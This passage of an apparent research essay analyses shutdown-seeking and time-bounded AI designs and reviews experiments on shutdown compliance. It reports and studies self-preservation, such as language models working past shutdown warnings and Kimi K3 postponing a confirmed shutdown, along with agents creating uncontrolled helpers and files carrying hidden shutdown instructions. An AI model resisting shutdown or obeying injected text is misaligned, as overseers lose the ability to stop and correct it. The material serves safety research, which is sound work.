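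Another commenter imagined an agent that sees a small chance of building a time machine after the deadline and going back to improve its score. davidad replied that the task is worth less than the penalty for staying on, but this doesn't help with an agent that has only a time-bounded objective and no such penalty. davidad also replied that reinforcement-learning algorithms treat past rewards as fixed. This argument may fail if training gives the agent a goal that differs from its reward, though davidad would bet against it.

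### Making sure of the shutdown

A participant in the same discussion raised a more practical problem. If the agent expects to be unsure whether it has really shut down, it has a strong incentive to keep some control over the world afterwards, so that something can complete the shutdown.

davidad replied by pointing to his theorem's assumption that some way of shutting down never fails, though he thought the assumption might have to be slightly stronger. For anything the agent might do, there may have to be another action that has the same effect on the outside world and also shuts the agent down for certain. Otherwise the agent might have to choose between finishing its task and being sure of stopping.

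The critic's objection, that no sensible agent would be completely certain of this, applies Cromwell's rule. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates it with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" story. Mickey Mouse orders the broomstick to fill a cauldron before 1pm. It scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and can't score more, so the goal is limited in space, time and score. But like the agent that keeps counting its paperclips, the broomstick is never quite sure that it has succeeded, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

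An agent could treat its off switch the same way. Let ε be the chance that the switch fails, and suppose the agent can give up *k* points to build a second agent, a guard, that is certain to turn it off in time. With davidad's penalty of 100*C* points, the guard is worth building if

ε × 100*C* > *k*

The table shows how high ε must be for a cheap guard and an expensive one.

| *C* | Penalty | Threshold for a guard that loses the agent 1 point | Threshold for a guard that loses it 20 points |
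|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% |

When davidad advised keeping *C* low, he meant low enough that 1/*C* was at least ε. That condition is too weak by itself. When ε equals 1/*C*, the expected penalty is 100 points, which is everything the agent could earn from its task, so the agent would give up nearly all its work to get a guard. To keep the incentive below 1 point, designers would need ε to be less than a hundredth of 1/*C*.

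It may still be enough if building a guard would lose the agent many points. A laundry robot may have no way to build one, but a software agent that can start another program may lose only a fraction of a point by doing so. davidad also thought an agent that learns only from experience would probably never see its switch fail, and would then act as though ε were zero. This protects people only while the agent knows less about its own hardware than they do.

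Because davidad's penalty can end after one step, the guard is useful to the agent only until then, or a little longer if the agent doubts its clock. But the agent has no reason to make the guard stop afterwards. An agent that wants to stay off forever has a reason to keep the guard running, since it can go on preventing restarts.

Arbital suggests having the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so that it can fill the cauldron once and stop. davidad's critic wondered whether such an agent, if it also had a shutdown deadline, might avoid turning itself into an unlimited optimiser, because that would be harder to shut down reliably. However, the 95% rule doesn't require a modest plan. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, and Arbital notes that the rule doesn't forbid the broomstick from destroying the world after 1pm.

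### Trade with longer-lived agents

davidad's laundry robot cares only about the next ten minutes, but it may share the world with agents that look further ahead. A commenter pointed out that such agents would help it now in exchange for resources later. The robot might build a child AI that lasts for a long time and seizes resources, then promise those resources to an agent that helps with the folding. davidad agreed and added the case to his post. He claimed only that his design avoids creating new reasons to seek long-term power, and said it does nothing about reasons that come from the robot's surroundings.

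Suppose the robot can fold ten shirts in ten minutes. If it spends two of those minutes building the child, it will fold only eight, but its partner will fold five more for it, for a total of 13. The robot accepts, and it would accept the same terms however much the child was going to take over. It has no use for control of the future, so it will trade that control for anything worth more than two shirts, whereas an agent with long-term plans of its own would demand much more.

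However, the robot has no reason to keep its side of the bargain once its ten minutes are up, so a sensible partner will want it to deliver its side first. Building a resource-gathering AI in two minutes is far-fetched, but many agents have passwords or account access that they could hand over immediately. Designers can reduce this danger by making an agent's passwords and permissions expire when its goal does.

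Another commenter suggested that short-lived agents could produce the same result by trading among themselves. Suppose each agent runs for ten minutes and a new one starts every five, so each overlaps with the next. The first agent gives up 1 point to build something that will be worth 8 points at minute 60, and sells it to the second for 1.5 points of help. Each agent resells it to the next for half a point more than it gave, until the twelfth, which is running at minute 60, gives 6.5 points and collects 8. Every agent gains within its own ten minutes, and together they carry out an hour-long plan.

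The trade fails if the agents expect that one of them won't find a buyer. It also fails if each agent starts only after the previous one has stopped, because a buyer can't help a seller that is no longer running. Operators can therefore block this kind of trade by running the agents one at a time, though the agents could still trade with longer-lived partners.

### Helpers without the same limits

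The child AI is one example of a wider problem. A commenter told davidad that time-bounded agents have no reason not to create successors without a time limit. Another couldn't see what incentive they would have to do so, but noted that the design doesn't discourage creating successors the way it discourages agents from running past their time limit.

The agent gains nothing from its helper running for a long time, but it also won't give up anything to prevent it. If adding a stop time to the helper would lower the agent's score by 0.1 points, the agent leaves it out. If adding one wouldn't change the score, the agent has no preference, and whether the helper gets a stop time depends on chance or on what is usual for such helpers.

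Soares and colleagues found this flaw in utility indifference. In their example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines a similar choice in a simulated car factory, where the agent can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal. The two options cost the same. One version of the agent is indifferent between them, while a modified version avoids the sub-agent that ignores the signal. Even the modified agent doesn't prepare for the delay before the signal takes effect. It waits until someone presses the button, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars during the delay.

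Hudson proposes penalising the agent for creating any helper that doesn't accept correction, or that would create others that don't. The penalty must exceed the difference in value between the agent's best and worst options. If those are worth 10 and 0, a penalty of 11 ensures that no forbidden helper is worth creating. Hudson also extends the agent's permission to refuse changes so that it covers the agent's helpers, which removes any reason to prefer helpers that people can't change. Hudson proves that, with the resulting goal, the limits carry over to every later generation of helpers.

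The proof assumes that designers know which actions create forbidden helpers. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, designers could list actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. That list would not include giving an existing model new instructions, since this involves no training.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also covers agents that create other agents. It splits the agent's objective into five parts and puts deference to people and access to the off switch ahead of the task. Its theorem bounds the probability that the agent will break a safety condition if training has taught it each part accurately enough and it plans nearly as well as possible. Assuming this is more realistic than assuming perfect training, but designers would still have to check that the agent's errors were small enough.

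Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent might create dangerous helpers. For example, if people promise to shut it down once it has produced enough paperclips, it may build specialised agents to speed up production. But they don't consider this a serious problem, because the agent would face much the same difficulties as a human designer. A helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. So the agent would want safe helpers, and Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build shutdown-seeking ones, since shutdown is a safe goal for almost any task.

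The weakness in this argument is that the agent and its operators care about different failures. In a 22-step job with a discount factor of 0.99, shutdown at the end is worth about 0.80 to the agent. Suppose an ordinary paperclip-making helper would cut the job to 11 steps, raising that value to about 0.90. A shutdown-seeking helper would need barriers and promises of its own, so it might cut the job only to 15 steps, raising the value to about 0.86. The agent would choose the ordinary helper unless that helper had more than about a 4% chance of preventing the agent's shutdown. A 50% chance that the helper would get out of control a month later wouldn't affect the choice, because the agent would already be shut down.

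Goldstein and Robinson's claim is more plausible if the helpers would cause trouble quickly, or if the agent wants to stay off and fears that a helper might restart it. But such an agent would have little use for a guard that wanted to shut itself down.

### Chains of short-lived agents

A helper can be the next agent to start, working from the previous agent's notes instead of running alongside it. Many language-model agents already work roughly this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes deployed agents as acting within one context window and then stopping, while the user decides when to start again and what to carry over. On longer jobs, the software often uses compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes its work, and the software discards the rest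 and continues from the summary. After each compaction, the model is in much the same position as a new agent reading its predecessor's notes.

Whether such a chain has a long horizon depends on what each agent wants. An agent that cares only about its own run has no reason to write useful notes, just as the daily copies in the earlier example had no reason to invest for the next day. But operators who want a month-long project finished need good notes, so they will ask for or reward them. If each agent then aims to advance the project described in the notes, the chain pursues a month-long goal even though no agent runs for more than an hour.

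This brings back the reason for self-preservation that Bostrom described for software, where some program must keep pursuing the goal but it needn't be the same one. An agent in the chain might accept its own shutdown and still try to ensure that the next agent starts, for example by scheduling a restart or hiding a copy of the notes.

Experiments suggest that goals survive these handovers better than limits do. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The instructions told the agents not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. A second model checked whether each summary included these rules.

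| Number of compactions | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 2.41 |
| 30 | 2.65 |

The rules disappeared even though the software included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Compacting more often had little effect on how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the rules.

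Summaries of 44 real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, losing 6.2% of users' instructions about what to build but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An instruction to stop at six o'clock resembles the second group, though the study didn't test one. The study also doesn't show that lost rules cause misbehaviour. In the program-building runs, the agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction.

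Operators can keep an agent from losing its limits by storing them separately from its notes. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested a tool that stores users' constraints separately from the summary. The tool kept over 90% of them, and agents followed them at least 93% of the time in three controlled settings. Ordinary summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding work. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for safety rules, called constraint pinning. A stop time that the surrounding software enforces doesn't depend on the notes.

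These remedies protect the limits but don't prevent a long-term plan from passing down the chain. Imperfect memory may weaken such a plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that agents use stored memories less reliably as irrelevant sessions accumulate, long before storage runs out. But developers are working to improve memory so that agents can complete longer projects, and the same improvements would help a harmful plan survive.

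A new agent may also adopt aims it wouldn't have developed itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether recent models would stray from an assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading job. Models that otherwise kept to the goal often strayed when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The experiment didn't test whether agents plan to outlast a deadline, but it shows that replacing an agent may not end its influence if the new one inherits its history.

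Operators could instead start each agent from the original instructions and the finished work, without its predecessor's notes. Salle and colleagues argue that agents on tasks like those in their paper can recover most of what they need from the files. Withholding the notes would remove the easiest route for passing on a plan, although an agent could still hide one in the work.

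## Whether training can produce these goals

The arguments so far have been about agents with exactly the goals their designers intended. But nobody can write such a goal directly into a neural network. Developers reward some behaviour or describe what they want in words, and then have to find out what the network has learned.

### What a reward for pressing the button teaches

Goldstein and Robinson admit that an agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down. It would then have an incentive to disable the button, so that pressing it would not shut the agent down.

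A badly written reward could also teach the agent to shut down again and again. Suppose a training run lasts 100 steps, each press of the shutdown button earns 10 points, and the agent comes back on after four steps off. Pressing the button at every opportunity would earn 200 points, compared with 10 for pressing it once. Designers can fix this by ending the run at the first press.

Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal, which led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations. If every training run ends at the first press of the button, at least four goals earn an agent the same reward, and they lead to different behavior only later.

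| Goal the agent learned | What it does if the button is disconnected | What it does about a possible restart |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | Presses it and keeps running | Nothing |
| End the current run | Looks for another way to shut down | Nothing |
| Stay off for good | Looks for another way to shut down | Tries to prevent it |
| Shut down as often as possible | Looks for another way to shut down | Tries to make sure it happens |

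Designers could disconnect the button in some training runs and reward the agent only when its computation actually stops. An agent that wanted only to press the button would then do badly. Designers would also need runs that continue after a restart to distinguish the other three goals. They need different training situations for each distinction, and can only add the situations they think of.

To train an agent to want to be shut down, developers need a reliable way to tell whether it has stopped. Goldstein and Robinson describe programmers who tried to train an agent to pick up a simulated ball. The agent learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it. If people judged shutdown by watching a screen, an agent could learn to look as if it were off.

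*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* calls something similar "playing dead", where an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. The paper proves that, apart from this case, a small enough change in the environment barely delays shutdown. Suppose that in one environment, every agent close enough to optimal shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, agents that are twice as close to optimal and don't play dead shut down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average. But the theorem applies to agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward, so it doesn't help if training has taught the agent some other goal.

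### Rewards for steps towards shutdown

An untrained agent may rarely find the button by chance, so designers may also want to reward it for getting closer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such rewards can go badly wrong.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing and most attempts to leave fail. When it gets out, it reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point for every step it stays. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

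Suppose the terminal goal is worth 100 points and the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state. A full circuit takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or about 1 point per step. Now suppose the designers know that the instrumental goal leads to something good, so they reward it with 2 points instead of −1. Under this mistaken reward, the circuit earns 1.02 points per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

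Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for a reward that mixes a state's true reward with its value. A state's value is how much reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards, compared with the agent's average. Any share of value in the mixture, however small, makes the agent get stuck if the terminal goal is worth enough and hard enough to revisit. With the numbers above, a 3% share is enough.

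Designers can make this mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common training method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain their choices. The algorithm assumes that people compare only what happens in the clips, but they may prefer a clip because of what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between clips one step long, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

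One example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. With a reward learned from human choices, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

An agent can shut down only once per run but can take steps towards shutdown repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent whose designers wanted it to shut down might therefore keep running to collect more reward for those steps. This is a hypothetical case that they didn't test experimentally.

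How likely this is depends on the agent's patience. Suppose shutting down earns 100 points once, and waiting beside the button earns 2 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 200 points, so the agent never presses the button. With a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 20, so it presses at once. Marklund and colleagues instead average the reward over unlimited time. A single reward of 100 adds nothing to that average, so any positive reward for waiting is enough to keep the agent running.

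This is a particular problem for Goldstein and Robinson's bargain, because the agent's useful work there is a step towards shutdown. If designers reward finished tasks as well as shutdown, they may get an agent that wants to finish tasks. It would look like a success, but it would have the usual reason to resist being turned off.

Designers who write the rewards themselves can avoid this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a method from 1999 for adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the agent gets points for moving towards the button and loses them for moving away, so it gains nothing by waiting or going in circles. The method doesn't remove value that has entered the reward through people's choices, and Marklund and colleagues think it may be too difficult to separate that value from the reward perfectly.

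### Agents that end their episodes early

Goldstein and Robinson suggest correcting an agent's attachment to its shutdown button by building the shutdown goal deeper into reinforcement learning. The agent would receive negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' model. Engineers already have some experience with shutdown goals produced this way, mostly from trying to remove them.

Many learning programs assign a value of 0 to everything after an episode ends, the same value that Martin and colleagues' model gives to death. With this rule, an agent that earns −1 at every step does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) mention this effect in passing in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They add that giving an agent 1 point per step for staying alive is enough to get a high score in some games, including *Breakout*, where the player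 bounces a ball against bricks with a paddle.

The problem is known in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's example. In one version, a second network is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. Depending on the reward formula, the rewards may all be positive or all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the resulting tendencies to prolong or end an episode survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign.

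*DERAIL* (2020) contains a test for both. The agent can move between two states until time runs out, or leave and end the episode early. Every step earns 1 point in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always leaves early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, even if it has learned nothing about either.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) fixes the bias by having the agent learn a reward for the state it enters after the episode ends. If that state also earns −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, ending the episode is worth −10, the same as continuing, so the agent has no reason to end it early.

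Negative rewards can therefore make real learning agents try to end the game they are playing, at least in simple simulations. But the effect depends on a coding convention that many engineers would consider a bug. An engineer who later fixed it would remove the agent's shutdown goal, perhaps without knowing it was there. The agents also learned only to end a game, which is much narrower than wanting to be shut down.

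### Time limits and restarts

Agents can also learn to time their actions to a deadline. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) told some agents how much time remained in each episode, much as davidad recommends. In one of their tasks, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but each later step in the trap loses 1. In a five-step episode, jumping on the first step scores −3 and jumping on the last scores 1. An agent that knows how much time remains can learn to wait until the last step to jump, while an agent that doesn't know does best by never jumping.

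The agents given the time remaining also did better on several standard control tasks. One of them, a simulated hopping robot, learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end to gain a little extra distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall did not lower its score, because nothing after the deadline counted, but it would have ended a longer run. A real robot with an expiring goal might similarly damage itself or anything nearby just before its deadline.

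A time limit in training doesn't guarantee a goal that expires, however. Pardo and colleagues also tried an algorithm that, when time runs out, adds its estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned. They trained a hopping robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Designers who want a time-bounded objective therefore have to check both the length of the episodes and how the algorithm handles the last step.

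None of these agents could change the time limit. The experiments show that training can produce behaviour that fits a deadline, but they don't show whether such an agent would leave an external timer alone.

In their main experiments, which concern survival, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The agents were rewarded only for curiosity, and they got more reward when they were worse at predicting what would happen next. The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so dying was just another event that took the agent back to the start of the game.

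The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that an agent has already seen the start of the game many times and can predict it well, so returning to it is dull. In *Breakout*, the brick pattern grows more complicated as the agent plays, and losing the last life resets the bricks to a plain wall.

Conitzer cites this as experimental support for the idea that AI systems may resist shutdown. It is a good example of self-preservation as an instrumental goal, because nobody rewarded the agents for staying alive. It also shows that promising a restart doesn't necessarily make an agent indifferent to being turned off, since the agent may care about where the restart leaves it. But an agent whose goal covered only the current episode wouldn't have this reason to avoid death, because it wouldn't care what happened after the restart.

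### Language models that work past a shutdown warning

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then from further training, so it's harder to say what goals they have. In most experiments on them, researchers give the model a task, tell it that it is about to be shut down, and see what it does.

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive of these that he knew of, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

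Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests greatly reduced their resistance. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad also reports a reply by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. They told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to use the command, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that people would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system.

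If the models had been trying to survive, this explanation should have made them resist more. The result fits better with a model that has two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. Thorstad draws a similar conclusion and adds that the experiment involved a single task and no serious harm. He also thinks most of the results for the models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for models that have been told to comply, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time before they were told to.

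Someone stopping an agent in an emergency may not explain the reason or the exact method. An agent that needs both before it will shut down is therefore still a problem, even if it has no wish to survive.

### ShutdownMod

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a larger test, *ShutdownMod*, in October 2026. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding assistants.

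The researchers ran 63,000 tests across the seven models, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording. The requests ranged from a plain instruction to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process. An agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers counted it as disobeying if it postponed, refused or kept working.

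The models disobeyed most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another test, they hid shutdown requests in files and other data that the agent read while working. The agent was supposed to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

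| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

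Without the signature check, an agent can't be sure whether a request comes from its operator or an attacker, so much of the disobedience in that column may be caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it obeyed every request it could check and rarely obeyed a hidden one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost everything, including most of the hidden requests.

Some agents confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench Verified and 11% on Terminal-Bench 2. They made up less than 1% of all tests in every setting.

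The reasons the agents gave were mostly about their work or the request. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of the disobedient responses put the task first. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% called the request suspicious, though few of those agents used the signature check. Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another case it confirmed a shutdown request, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted a fix it had finished. The researchers warn that an agent's stated reason may not be its real one.

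The test covers only part of the shutdown problem. The agents couldn't prevent a request from arriving, and they were pursuing goals that someone had just given them, so the results don't show what an agent would do for a goal it had acquired in training. On the two sets of test tasks, the researchers didn't carry out the agents' commands, so an agent only had to give the right answer to count as stopping. Other AI models, acting as judges, easily recognised those two sets as tests, but they rated the SWE-chat sessions about as likely to be tests as transcripts of real use.

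The hidden requests are the closest ShutdownMod comes to measuring whether models welcome shutdown, but they don't measure it well. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped because a file told it to, which shows that it follows instructions too readily. A shutdown-seeking agent would look for a way to stop without being asked, and would give something up to do so. ShutdownMod gives agents no opportunity to do this.

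### Stating the goal or training it in

With a language model, designers could write "your goal is to be shut down" in the prompt instead of using a reward. Anyone can read such a goal, and designers can change it quickly. This approach also avoids some of the earlier problems, because a model that understands English already has some idea of the difference between pressing a button and being off.

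Conitzer objects that the prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's behavior. In his example, the prompt conflicts with earlier training. The model has learned to complete every objective, so it finishes its work before shutting down. Kimi K3 did the same thing on a small scale when it postponed a confirmed shutdown to finish a fix.

Stronger wording can resolve such a conflict, as it did with Grok 4. But under this design, the agent also has to do useful work while shutdown is unavailable. If the prompt makes shutdown more important than anything else, the agent may spend all its time looking for a way to shut down. If the wording is weaker, the agent may keep working on its task out of habit, even when it could shut down. Designers would have to find wording between the two, and the experiments so far suggest that it would differ from model to model.

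A goal in the prompt is also easy to lose or replace. Salle and colleagues found that agents on long jobs often drop instructions when they summarise their work. The hidden requests in ShutdownMod show that text in an ordinary file can stop some models. Someone could presumably use such text to tell a shutdown-seeking agent that its goal had changed, or that it had already shut down and should carry on.

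Training the goal in should make it harder to dislodge, but it also makes it harder to inspect. Designers can compare a prompt with what the agent does, whereas they have to infer a trained goal mostly from the agent's behaviour. Conitzer notes that a system trained on the right objective may end up pursuing a different one, and may appear to pursue the right one only when people evaluate it. He also considers that a capable AI might start to care about something nobody gave it as a goal, such as learning about the world or its own survival.

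Some evidence suggests that training can change how models treat shutdown. Cullen and colleagues used training to make language models less likely to influence their own shutdown in multiple-choice tests. But neither that result nor the MONA experiments, which didn't involve shutdown, show that training can give a model a stable wish to shut down.

Designers could also combine the two methods by training a model on many stated goals, including some that expire and some that consist of shutting down, and rewarding it for acting on whichever goal the prompt contains. Earlier training would then interfere less with the prompted goal. But the model would still have learned how to treat such goals from a limited set of examples, so it could misread them in new situations.

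### An experiment with shutdown as the goal

None of the language-model experiments described here gives the model the goal of being shut down, or a goal that expires. An experiment that did could start with four versions of one model: one with an ordinary task, one given the shutdown goal in its prompt, one given it through training, and one given it both ways. Each would work in a closed environment with an off switch that actually ended the run.

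Researchers could begin by deducting a tenth of the agent's score when it presses its shutdown switch. If it still presses the switch, it wants shutdown more than those points. They could then disconnect the switch and provide a less obvious way to turn off the program. An agent that keeps pressing the disconnected switch has learned to want to press the switch itself. They could also let the agent delete its backups before it shuts down, to find out whether it wants to stay off permanently.

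The next step would be to lock the switch and offer to open it after five tasks. This would test whether the agent will work in exchange for shutdown, which matters at least as much as whether it wants to shut down. In some runs, the operators would also shut down any agent that produced something alarming. If the shutdown-seeking versions misbehaved more often than the ordinary version in those runs, that would be direct evidence for the objection about coercion.

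Researchers could try to train a goal that expires by rewarding the agent only for work up to step 100, then test it by offering two trades. Before the deadline, the agent could give up 1 point to gain 10 points afterwards. Just before the timer goes off, it could give up 1 point to keep running. An agent with a time-bounded objective should refuse both trades. A second agent with the same timer but no time limit on its goal should accept them if it is patient enough. Researchers could then compare the two agents to measure how much the goal contributes to the refusals.

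The researchers would need to repeat all this with many wordings, and with a standing instruction to finish every task, since a single sentence changed Grok 4's result from 67% to 2%. They could also place the tests inside recordings of real work, as Biyani and colleagues did, to make them harder for the model to recognise. Otherwise, an agent that had never acquired the shutdown goal might press the switch only because it could tell the researchers wanted it to.
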